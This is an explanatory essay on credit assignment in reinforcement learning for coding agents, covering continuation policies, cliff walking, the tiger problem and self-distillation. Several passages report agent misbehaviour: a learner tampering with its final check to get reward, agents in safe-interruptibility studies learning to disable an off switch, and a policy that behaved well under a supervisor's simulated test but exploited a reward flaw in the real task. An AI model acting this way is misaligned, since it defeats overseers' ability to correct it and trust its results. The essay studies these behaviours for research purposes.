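# Whose policy should define a step's counterfactual value when training agents

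## How a step's value depends on who acts next

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and rewarding good outcomes. At each point the agent is in some state (the situation so far) and takes an action, which leads to a new state. Its policy is the rule, usually a probability distribution, for choosing the next action based on what it has seen. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent earns more reward. For a language model that fixes software, an action might be editing a file or running a command, and the reward often comes only at the end, when hidden tests check whether the fix works.

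When a long run ends in a single reward, it is hard to tell which steps earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, mentions one setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (fragments of words) per software task. GRPO, a common training method, compares a run's final reward with the average over several runs at the same task. It then gives every token in the run the same credit, so a wrong command in turn 3 gets the same credit as dozens of good steps after it.

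The obvious refinement is to score each step by how much it improves the outcome. That improvement depends partly on the step and partly on the continuation policy, which is the policy assumed to act after the step. The continuation policy could be a reference policy, meaning one that training does not change, such as a teacher or an earlier model. It could also be the current version of the learner, the policy being trained, or the optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward given some stated information.

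### A patch and an optional test

The following example and its numbers are invented. A coding agent has written a patch, a change to a program meant to fix a bug. It can now test the patch or skip the test. The test is a verification step, which is an action that checks work or gathers evidence.

The patch is faulty with probability $p = 0.3$, and the agent can't tell by looking. A correct final patch earns a reward of 1 and a faulty one earns 0. Running the test subtracts $k = 0.05$ from the final reward. The test fails on every faulty patch and passes on every correct one. After a failed test, the continuation policy repairs the fault with probability $r$. If the agent skips the test, the continuation policy still catches and repairs a fault with probability $c$. Repairs don't reduce the reward, and correct patches stay correct.

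The Q-value of an action is the expected final reward after taking that action in a given state and then following a named continuation policy. Writing $\mu$ for the continuation policy and $R$ for the final reward,

$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \text{take } a \text{ in } s, \text{ then follow } \mu\right].$$

In the example there is a $1-p$ chance that the patch was fine all along, and otherwise everything rests on the repair:

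$$Q^{\mu}(\text{test}) = (1-p) + pr - k, \qquad Q^{\mu}(\text{skip}) = (1-p) + pc.$$

The difference between two such Q-values, under the same continuation policy, is a contrast. For testing against skipping it is

$$Q^{\mu}(\text{test}) - Q^{\mu}(\text{skip}) = p(r-c) - k.$$

Two more quantities come up constantly. The state value is the expected final reward when the named policy also picks the next action, so it is an average of Q-values weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The advantage is the Q-value of an action minus that average:

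$$V^{\mu}(s) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, Q^{\mu}(s,a), \qquad A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s).$$

To measure how much a step helped, we must first choose who acts afterward and what to compare the step with. A contrast lets us make these choices separately, but in an advantage, the policy that finishes the task also supplies the alternative, which is its own usual behavior in that state. Zhang's survey uses the term "protocol-specific contrast" to make the same point, that changing the reference action or the continuation policy defines a different quantity, and that calling all of these quantities "credit" hides the difference.

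Medical statisticians have for years separated the choice of comparison treatment from the assumption about later treatments. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) explains how to learn rules for a series of treatment decisions from patient records. Its contrast compares a treatment with a reference treatment (often none), while its Q-function assumes that every later decision follows the optimal rule. In a simulated example with two decisions, Wang and Tom estimate the best second treatment for each patient, replace the recorded outcome with the predicted outcome under that treatment, and then score the first decision. The first treatment can therefore get credit for an excellent second treatment that the patient never received. This is sensible if doctors will follow the optimal rule from now on, but otherwise the score doesn't measure the first treatment's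 value under the decisions they will actually make.

### Two changes of sign

Suppose first that skipping the test means submitting the patch at once. There is no later chance to find the fault, so $c = 0$, and skipping is worth 0.70 under any continuation policy. The value of testing depends on how often that policy repairs the fault. The contrast is $0.3 \times 0.1 - 0.05 = -0.02$ for a weak reference policy that repairs one fault in ten, $+0.10$ for a learner that repairs half of them, and $+0.25$ for an optimal agent that repairs them all.

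Now suppose that the fault can also show up later without a test, for example because the program crashes when the agent builds the next part. The optimal agent repairs the fault as surely after a crash as after a failed test, so $r = c = 1$. For the learner, $c$ is only $0.1$, because a later crash is harder to trace than a failed test.

| Continuation policy | Can the fault surface later? | $r$ | $c$ | Q-value of testing | Q-value of skipping | Contrast |
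|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reference | no | 0.1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Learner | no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Optimal | no | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.25 |
| Learner | yes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | +0.07 |
| Optimal | yes | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.05 |

The sign changes between the first two rows because a test only provides information, and its value depends on how well the next actor uses it. The test has a 30% chance of finding a fault, which raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points when the weak reference acts next and by 15 when the learner does. After the same 5-point penalty for running the test, its net value is negative with the weak reference and positive with the learner.

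In the other change of sign, the test has negative value for the optimal agent and positive value for the learner. When the fault can surface later, the optimal agent produces a correct patch whether or not the test is run, so the test only lowers the total reward. The learner can't count on recovering later, so the test is still worth running.

A better continuation policy can therefore make checking look either more or less valuable. The contrast grows if the policy is better at using the test result and shrinks if it is better at managing without it. Testing is worthwhile exactly when $r - c$ exceeds $k/p$, which is one sixth here.

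The learner's contrast of $+0.10$ is an average over patches that look alike to the agent. Testing a sound patch gains nothing, so the contrast there is $-0.05$, while for a faulty patch it is $0.5 - 0.05 = +0.45$. This difference matters when the contrast is measured instead of derived. Zhang shows that restoring the same state, running each action from it and letting the same policy finish both branches gives an unbiased estimate of the contrast, but the estimate is for whatever mix of states the experimenter restores. Restoring one sound patch a thousand times would give a precise estimate near $-0.05$ and make testing look useless. The agent needs the average over patches because it has to decide whether to test before it sees the result.

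### The same choice in real coding agents

A real agent can also have a bad test. In *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a test from the bug report and another repairs the code, revising its patch when the test fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, the repair model resolved 61.2% of the tasks without any test, 57.3% with tests written by the same underlying model, and 65.3% with tests from a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol. The repair model was the same throughout, but only 22.2% of the weaker model's tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the known correct repair, compared with 87.8% of the stronger model's.

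The perfect test in the invented example can't produce that kind of harm, but it's easy to add. Let the test catch a fault only with probability $d$, and let it raise a false alarm on a sound patch with probability $f$, after which the continuation policy breaks the patch with probability $b$. The contrast becomes

$$p\,d\,(r-c) - (1-p)\,f\,b - k.$$

The damage a bad test does depends partly on who acts next. Suppose the learner has $r = 0.5$ and $c = 0$, and the test is a poor one, with $d = 0.5$ and $f = 0.2$. If the learner can tell a false alarm from a real one, so that $b = 0$, the contrast is $+0.025$ and the test is still just worth running. If the learner breaks half of the sound patches that the test wrongly rejects, the contrast is $-0.045$.

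Tao and colleagues also kept the tests fixed and changed the repair model. Tests from their trained test writer added 2.9 points for the original repair model and 4.3 points for one trained to use such feedback, as we would expect if training raised $r$. This is weak evidence, though, because the two repair models started from different patches (the trained one already resolved 68.3% with no test), and Tao and colleagues warn against attributing the difference only to skill at using feedback. Training also did almost nothing to protect the repair model from bad tests, since tests from the untrained test writer lowered the original repair model's score by 3.9 points and the trained one's by 3.7.

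In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked at about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified and asked what would have happened if each run had ended earlier. They measured a run's worth as success times some value, minus cost, which is the same form as the reward in the invented example. In runs where Qwen3.6-27B's own tests passed, 42% of the cost came after the first pass in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold (the software that carries out a model's commands), and 66% did in another scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, 80–87% of these runs ended with the patch the model already had when its tests first passed.

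Advising an agent to keep checking after its tests pass can help or hurt, depending on what the agent does next. In the second scaffold, SWE-agent, the model changed its patch after a pass in 40% of the runs that an early-stopping rule would have cut short, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. Stopping early lowered the success rate by 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised the success rate and saved money.

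### From contrasts to advantages

Training methods mostly use advantages rather than contrasts, so we now return to the simple case, with a perfect test and no second chance after skipping, and express its numbers as advantages.

Suppose the learner currently tests 80% of the time. Its Q-values are 0.80 for testing and 0.70 for skipping, so the state value is $0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.78$. Testing has an advantage of $+0.02$ and skipping has an advantage of $-0.08$. The gap between them is still 0.10. The advantage of testing is small only because the learner usually tests, which puts the state value close to the Q-value of testing. If the learner tested 99% of the time, the advantage of testing would be $+0.001$. If it tested 20% of the time, the advantage would be $+0.08$. A tiny advantage for a verification step therefore doesn't mean the step is useless.

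Under the optimal policy, the agent always tests here, so the state's value is the Q-value of testing, 0.95. Testing therefore gets an advantage of 0 and skipping gets $-0.25$. No action in any task can have a positive advantage under the optimal policy, because a state's value is then the highest Q-value available there. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes the optimal advantage as regret with the sign reversed, where regret is the expected reward that a choice loses compared with acting optimally.

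(When the fault can surface later, skipping becomes the perfect step. It then scores 0 under the optimal policy and testing scores $-0.05$, while for a learner that tests 80% of the time testing scores $+0.014$ and skipping $-0.056$.)

So a score of zero can mean that a step was as good as possible or that it was about as good as what the learner usually achieves, depending on which policy was used to compute the score. Readers can't tell which it means unless they know the policy.

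### Which policy the training formula uses

For the most direct way of training a policy, mathematics settles the question. Let $\theta$ stand for the learner's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for its policy and $J(\theta)$ for its expected final reward. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises $J$ fastest. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that

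$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $d^{\pi}(s)$ measures how often the learner reaches state $s$. The Q-value in the formula is the learner's own, $Q^{\pi}$, and nobody put it there as a matter of taste. A small change to what the learner does at one step leaves its behavior at the other steps as it was, so what the change is worth depends on what the present learner would make of it. (The learner's later steps may change in the same update, but the formula counts those changes separately, at the states where they happen.)

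In practice one subtracts a baseline from the Q-value, or from the reward that stands in for it. Any baseline $b(s)$ that depends only on the state leaves the expected update as it was. The reason takes one line. The action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

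(A baseline that varies with the action doesn't come out of the sum like this and can bias the update, as *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) points out.)

Subtracting a baseline makes the updates from individual runs more consistent without changing their average, as the patch example shows. Suppose one parameter sets the learner's chance of testing through a logistic curve. When the learner tests 80% of the time, each run in which it tests moves the parameter by 0.2 times the score, and each run in which it skips moves it by $-0.8$ times the score. With raw Q-values, these updates are $+0.16$ and $-0.56$. Each one pushes the learner toward whatever it just did, and only the average over many runs, $0.8 \times 0.16 - 0.2 \times 0.56 = 0.016$, favors testing. With advantages, the updates are $+0.004$ and $+0.064$.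 Both favor testing, and their average is still 0.016.

The advantage enters training because the state value is the usual baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists mistaking the baseline's effect for a change in the reward as a common confusion, and stresses that a baseline is neither a penalty nor an extra reward. The $-0.08$ that the learner gets when it skips the test is therefore not a penalty added to its reward.

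The Q-value of skipping also depends only on the state, so it can serve as the baseline too. Testing then scores $+0.10$, which is the contrast, and skipping scores 0. The average update is again $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.016$. As long as every action in the state is compared with the same alternative, the choice of alternative affects only the noise in the update.

The choice of continuation policy can change the sign of the average update. With the weak reference's Q-values, the average update becomes $0.16 \times (-0.02) = -0.0032$, so training teaches the learner to stop testing even though testing raises its success. When the fault can surface later, the optimal policy's Q-values also reverse the sign, giving $-0.008$ instead of the $+0.0112$ given by the learner's own Q-values.

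### Why the learner is only the default

This makes the learner the natural first choice, since its own Q-values show how to improve its current policy. But the guarantee applies to small changes to the policy, and Sutton and colleagues prove only that a method of this kind converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, though a much better one may exist.

The patch example contains such a trap. Suppose the learner starts out as poor at repairs as the weak reference, with $r = 0.1$ and no second chance after skipping. Its own contrast for testing is then $-0.02$, so training correctly discourages testing, which lowers the learner's expected return at this skill level. But the learner can practice repairs only after a failed test, and as its testing rate falls from 80% to 5%, the share of runs that include a failed test falls from 24% to 1.5%. Unless its repair success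 rate rises above one in six before it stops testing, the learner ends up submitting untested patches and earning 0.70, while an agent that tests and repairs reliably would earn 0.95.

The optimal policy's Q-values would have avoided this. They put the contrast at $+0.25$ from the start of training, so the learner would have kept testing, at a loss of 0.02 per run, while it learned to make repairs. That is worthwhile if the learner can in fact learn to make them, but otherwise the loss continues indefinitely. Where faults can surface later, the optimal policy's Q-values would also lead a learner with $c = 0.1$ to skip tests that it still needs, because they are computed for a policy with a skill that the learner may never acquire.

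A middle course is to keep the learner's own Q-values and add advantages under a separate policy as extra rewards, as Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) do in *Rewarding Progress*. They note that adding the learner's own advantages instead would produce the same update as rewarding the outcome alone.

Reward tampering is another reason to consider policies other than the learner's. Suppose that, after some failed tests, the learner gets its reward by tampering with the final check instead of repairing the patch. Because $r$ counts those runs as successes, they raise the Q-value of testing under the learner's own policy, but not under a fixed reference policy that never tampers.

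## Perfect play afterward: the cliff and tiger problems

Q-values for the optimal policy leave out every mistake the learner will make later. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, uses a walk along the edge of a cliff to show how this affects training.

### Two ways to value a step beside a cliff

The agent moves on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, the size used in the code in *Numerical Computing with Python*. It starts in the bottom left corner, and its goal is the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are the cliff. Each move (up, down, left or right) earns −1, so shorter paths are better, but stepping onto the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the agent makes the move with the highest estimated value nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the four moves at random.

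Sutton and Barto compare two learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Both keep a table with an estimated Q-value for every square and move, and correct one entry after each move. Suppose that move $a$ in square $s$ earned $r$ and led to square $s'$. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, makes the correction

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

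SARSA, short for "state, action, reward, state, action", makes the correction

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $a'$ is the move that the agent actually makes next. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each correction goes, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (here it is 1, so there is no discounting).

Q-learning and SARSA differ only in which next move they use to update the table. Q-learning uses the highest value for the new square, whatever the agent does there, so its table approaches the Q-values of the optimal policy. SARSA uses the value of the agent's actual next move. Beside the cliff, that move is a random step over the edge 2.5% of the time (a 10% chance of a random move, times one in four), so SARsA's values include the risk of falling through random moves.

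From the first square above the cliff, the goal is 11 moves away along the edge, so Q-learning's value for moving right settles at −11. Moving up a row first makes the trip 13 moves, so the value for moving up settles at −13, and Q-learning prefers the edge. But for a learner that still explores, each move along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of losing about 100. The expected loss from a single such move is 2.5, which is more than the 2 lost to the detour's extra moves. Over ten such moves, the chance of falling at least once is $1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 22\%$, ignoring other slips.

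Q-learning learned the path along the edge, and SARSA learned a longer one through the upper part of the grid. In Sutton and Barto's graph of rewards during training, SARSA levels off at about −25 per episode and Q-learning at about −50. Falls account for most of the difference. A learner that keeps to the edge falls about 0.3 times per episode, which lowers its reward by more than 30 on top of the penalty for its moves.

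If exploration gradually falls to zero, both algorithms converge to the path along the edge, because the learner then acts as Q-learning assumes. Each table is therefore correct for the behavior it assumes. If the designers train with exploration and then switch it off, Q-learning's path earns −13, while a detour along the top row earns −17. If the slips continue, SARSA's path is better. A language-model agent makes many of its mistakes because it lacks skill, and switching off exploration doesn't remove those mistakes.

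### When ignoring what happens next is safer

Sometimes designers want a learner to disregard what will happen after a step. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and bring it inside. The lost reward gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant the interruptions to be part of the task. A more capable agent might learn to disable the shutdown button.

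Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as another policy briefly taking over the agent's actions. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, its own policy converges to the one that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning can satisfy this definition, because its update uses the best next action even when a person has forced a different one. SARSA's update uses the forced action, which lowers the value of whatever led up to it. (A simple modification makes SARSA safely interruptible too.)

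One of their examples shows how an agent can come to avoid interruption. The agent can earn 0.9 per step in a protected state, where nobody can interrupt it, or 1 per step in an exposed state, where an interruption may force it to take an action that earns nothing. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, so the protected state is worth 1.8 and the exposed state is worth 2 without interruptions. When interruptions come at least half the time, going to the exposed state is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account stays in the protected state.

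The guarantee for Q-learning holds only if the task has bounded rewards and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, and exploration must fade. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, which constant interruptions would prevent, so a press of the button can't always take effect at first, and the probability that it does can rise toward 1 only slowly. An agent repairing real software will never revisit every state repeatedly, so for such agents the theorem indicates what the update rule is meant to achieve but doesn't guarantee it.

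The difference comes from the continuation policy that the update assumes. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that it doesn't come from whether learning is on-policy (as in SARSA) or off-policy (as in Q-learning), where the update evaluates a policy other than the one acting. When something can replace the agent's chosen action, there are two ways to write SARSA's update. "Empirical" SARSA uses the action that was carried out, while "virtual" SARSA draws the next action from the learner's own policy, as if nothing would replace it. Virtual SARSA is on-policy, yet it ends up ignoring the modifications, just like Q-learning.

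Langlois and Everitt tested this in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the switch alone, while empirical SARSA and an evolutionary algorithm that selects policies by their total reward learned to disable it. In the other, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA went for the whisky, while empirical SARSA and the evolutionary algorithm avoided it. An algorithm that ignores interruptions also doesn't account for the random moves that follow the whisky, the same mistake as in the cliff problem. To get both cases right, the designers have to decide which modifications to the agent's actions count as part of the environment.

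In a third test, the agent could exploit a flaw in its reward. Before the real task, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in a simulation and aborted the task if the policy exploited the flaw there. Q-learning and virtual SARSA tried to exploit the flaw in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor kept catching them. The evolutionary algorithm produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that got caught arguably preferable, because their behavior makes the faulty reward obvious.

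### Listening for the tiger

In the cliff problem, the agent can always see where it is. Checking matters when something is hidden, and the usual small example is the tiger problem from *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). An agent stands before two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's true side 85% of the time. After the agent opens either door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

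Opening a door without listening is worth $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$ on average. After one report, the agent can pick the door that seems safe, but this is still worth only

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5.$$

If a second report agrees with the first, the probability that the door is safe rises to $0.85^2 / (0.85^2 + 0.15^2) \approx 0.970$, and opening it is worth about $+6.7$. If the reports disagree, they cancel out and the probability returns to $0.5$.

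The best plan is to listen until one side has two more reports than the other, or five more if listening is only 65% accurate. The first report never justifies opening a door, so a rule that scored it by its immediate effect on that decision would give it no value. It is still worth getting because the agent will listen again.

(The restart matters here. If the game ended at the first door, it would be better to wait for a lead of three, which earns about 5.2 on average compared with 4.0 for a lead of two. But a lead of three takes longer to reach, so when the game restarts it earns less per turn.)

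### The QMDP shortcut and a free wait

Finding the best plan for such problems is hard. Kaelbling and colleagues report that even their improved exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 hidden states and 15 possible observations. A popular shortcut is QMDP, which comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. MDP stands for Markov decision process, which in its basic form is a problem where the agent always sees the current state. QMDP first solves the problem as if the hidden state were visible, and then averages the resulting Q-values over what the agent believes:

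$$Q_{\text{MDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q^*(s,a).$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability that the hidden state is $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the Q-value of action $a$ for an optimal agent that can see $s$. QMDP therefore assumes the agent is uncertain when it chooses its next action but fully informed afterward.

For simplicity, suppose the game ends when the agent opens a door. QMDP assumes the agent will see the tiger after listening once and then open the safe door, so it values listening at $-1 + 10 = 9$ whatever the agent has heard. Opening a door that is safe with probability $p$ has an expected value of $110p - 100$, which exceeds 9 only when $p$ is above 0.991. A QMDP agent therefore listens until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other, which happens to be the best plan for this version of the game.

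But it reaches that answer for the wrong reason. If the agent also had a "wait" action that gives zero reward, changes nothing and provides no information, QMDP would value waiting at $0 + 10 = 10$.

| QMDP value of | No reports yet | One side two ahead | One side three ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the likelier door | −45 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Listening | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Waiting | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Waiting scores exactly 1 higher than listening, whatever the agent believes, because listening carries a penalty of 1. Waiting also scores higher than opening a door unless the agent is already certain where the tiger is. The agent learns nothing by waiting, so it waits forever and earns 0, while the best plan would earn about 5.2. In the original game, where the problem restarts, waiting still scores 1 higher than listening because neither action moves the tiger.

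QMDP wrongly assumes that the agent will know where the tiger is after its next action. An agent with that knowledge can choose the best door, which is worth $\sum_s b(s) \max_a Q^*(s,a) = 10$, while opening a door without it is worth only $\max_a \sum_s b(s)\, Q^*(s,a) = -45$. The difference of 55 is the value of full knowledge before any listening, and QMDP includes it in the value of every action that leaves the doors closed, even doing nothing.

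Assuming an optimal continuation policy doesn't in itself cause this. The agent that listens until one side is ahead is also optimal, given only the reports, and its Q-values strongly favor listening over opening a door at the start. (In the one-door game, a single wait wouldn't lower its expected return, because it could still listen on the next turn.) In the patch-testing example, the optimal agent couldn't see the fault either, so its Q-values could favor testing. But no report can change what an agent does if it already knows the hidden answer, so evidence has no value to that agent and only the penalty for gathering it remains.

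### Teachers that have seen the solution

Suppose a teacher can see the tiger, and a learner that can't see it copies the teacher. The teacher opens the safe door at once and never listens. The learner can copy only the teacher's average behavior, which is to open each door half the time, so it earns −45 on average, while the teacher earns 10.

Some methods for training language models use teachers with this kind of advantage. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the learner writes an answer to a problem. The teacher is usually a frozen copy of the same model whose prompt also contains a worked solution, known as privileged information. Given the learner's answer, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at each position, and training moves the learner's probabilities toward them. This gives feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives the whole run a single score.

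The teacher's probabilities aren't Q-values, but comparing them with the learner's gives something that works much like an advantage. For a problem $x$, a solution $c$ that only the teacher sees, and an answer $y$, the signal at token $t$ is

$$\log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A positive value means the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the learner does, and training tends to reinforce that token. The danger is that a model with the solution in its prompt is unlikely to write "wait, let me check".

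Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words that signal hesitation, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to 100 mathematics problems. The average was 182.5 per answer when the prompt contained only the problem, and 8.8 when it also contained a full solution with its reasoning. The answers were also much shorter with the solution, but that explains only part of the drop, since the rate fell from about 14 to 5 per 1,000 tokens.

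Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Training on answers it had written without help lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on answers it had written with the solution available lowered the score to 20.2%. Correct answers were not enough, because the model learned from the second set to reason as if it already had a solution.

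### What the learner picks up

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) isolates the effect of showing the teacher a solution. The learner was Qwen3-1.7B, a small "thinking" model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the teacher was the larger Qwen3-8B. When the teacher saw only the problem, the learner's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher also saw a solution, accuracy fell to 35.0%. The learner's use of "wait" barely changed in the first case, from 3.85 to 3.79 per 1,000 tokens, but dropped to 2.54 in the second.

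They also scored the same text with both teachers. The teacher without privileged information supported words that signal a change of mind, while the teacher that had this information discouraged them, even in a run that went on to reach the right answer. At one point in that run, the second teacher's signal for "but" was −12.7, so it gave the word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the learner did.

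When five thinking models learned from copies of themselves that had seen the solutions, all five lost accuracy, by between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points. Words such as "check" and "verify" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, and words for backtracking and hedging declined slightly. The loss of accuracy appeared mainly when the models could write 32,000 tokens or more. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as before or better. We would expect this pattern if training had removed checks that help only when the models have room to act on them.

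Kaur and colleagues say they haven't shown that the loss of hesitation caused the drop in accuracy. Kim and colleagues come closer to showing it. They trained a model with GRPO while penalizing words that express doubt, and its answers became shorter and less accurate, though the damage was smaller than with self-distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), by much the same team, describes a related experiment without privileged information. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's accuracy fell from 50% to 30% after it was trained on correct answers it had written under an instruction to express no doubt.

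However, self-distillation can lower accuracy without reducing a model's words of doubt. *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary self-distillation lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 59.4% to 52.5%, while its rate of hesitation words barely changed, from 13.7 to 13.9 per 1,000 tokens. But the share of answers that appealed to a solution the model had never seen, with phrases like "the provided solution", rose from 13.6% to 66.7%. A learner can evidently pick up habits that make sense only for its teacher.

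A teacher that sees the solution can apparently use it to reach the right result without noticing where the learner went wrong. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) found that seeing the solution raised teachers' success on very hard problems from under 3% to between 41% and 64%, and helped them recover from errors in a learner's partial answer. But when asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, the same teachers flagged only 13–25.5% of the faulty ones.

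Learners benefited most when the teacher used its thinking mode and the learner trained and took its tests with thinking mode off. In that setup, teachers that saw only the problem produced better learners than teachers that also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the teacher's thinking mode.

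Some of what looks like the effect of knowing the answer may come from the prompt itself. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) reports that, in mathematics with 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, much of the training signal came from the wording of the teacher's prompt rather than the particular solution in it. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the effect also depended on the model. For models trained to follow instructions, a known answer could act as a cue to reconsider the learner's reasoning. The tiger teacher has no such cue, so the analogy with QMDP is only partial.

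Less doubt isn't always harmful. Kim and colleagues point to chemistry exercises of just six types, where self-distillation shortened answers and raised scores. In their own mathematics experiments, self-distilled models learned quickly from 128 problems or fewer but did poorly on problems unlike those they had trained on. Checking helps little when the first attempt is nearly always right, which may be close to true when a model is repeatedly given the same few types of problem.

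### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to give the teacher less information. Kaur and colleagues found that a teacher that saw only the final answer did less damage than one that saw the full solution. Kim and colleagues got a similar result by removing the reasoning and keeping only the final write-up, though accuracy was still below that of the untrained model. They also recommend keeping the teacher fixed. If the teacher changes along with the learner, a more confident learner produces a more confident teacher, which in turn makes the learner more confident.

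When Chen and colleagues told the teacher to double-check every step without looking back at the solution, the learner did worse than with ordinary self-distillation. Their own method directly changes the teacher's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it reads), pushing them toward reconsideration and away from citing the solution. With this method, Qwen3-4B reached 61.1% accuracy, up from 59.4% before training. Qwen3-8B gained 0.8 points over the untrained model, and a third model ended 0.6 points below where it started. The test had only 90 problems with four attempts at each, so differences this small are weak evidence. The method clearly undoes most of the harm, but it is less clear that the privileged teacher then adds any benefit.

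Other proposals try to separate what the solution contributes from how it changes the teacher's style. Purified OPSD, which Chen and colleagues used for comparison, subtracts from the teacher's signal what would be predicted from the solution alone, without the problem. It brought Qwen3-4B back to exactly 59.4%. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) contrasts a teacher given a correct solution with one given an incorrect solution, so that the changes in style cancel out. It also describes two methods that aim to preserve exploration by pushing the learner away from the teacher with the correct solution.

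The teacher can also adapt to the learner. *VISTA* (2026) moves the teacher toward the learner where they disagree most, but only on answers that have passed a check. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) adjusts the teacher's targets, and how strongly training pushes toward them, to suit what the learner can currently absorb. *TeachBack* (2026) trains the teacher to teach. Between steps 50 and 250 of that training, the teacher's expressions of uncertainty rose by 50.4% and its backtracking by 68.4%, but its verification rose by only 11.5%.

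*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) instead has a stronger model take over after the learner, an agent that works through a computer's command line, produces a candidate solution. The stronger model continues from the same point with the same history, and the learner trains on how the stronger model verifies and repairs the candidate. If the stronger model has no hidden solution to consult, it too has to run a test to find out whether the candidate works, so the learner sees the test as well as the repair.

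## Learning to search: a teacher, the learner or a mixture finishes

Handing a half-finished task from a learner to a stronger model predates language-model agents. Researchers compared such handovers a decade ago when training programs to label and parse sentences. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy et al., 2015) compares what happens when a teacher, the learner or a mixture of the two finishes each trial.

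### Roll-in and roll-out

One of their tasks is part-of-speech tagging, in which a program marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For "John saw Mary" the correct tags are noun, verb, noun. The program works from left to right, so a state is the sentence plus the tags chosen so far, and an action is the next tag. The loss is the number of wrong tags at the end.

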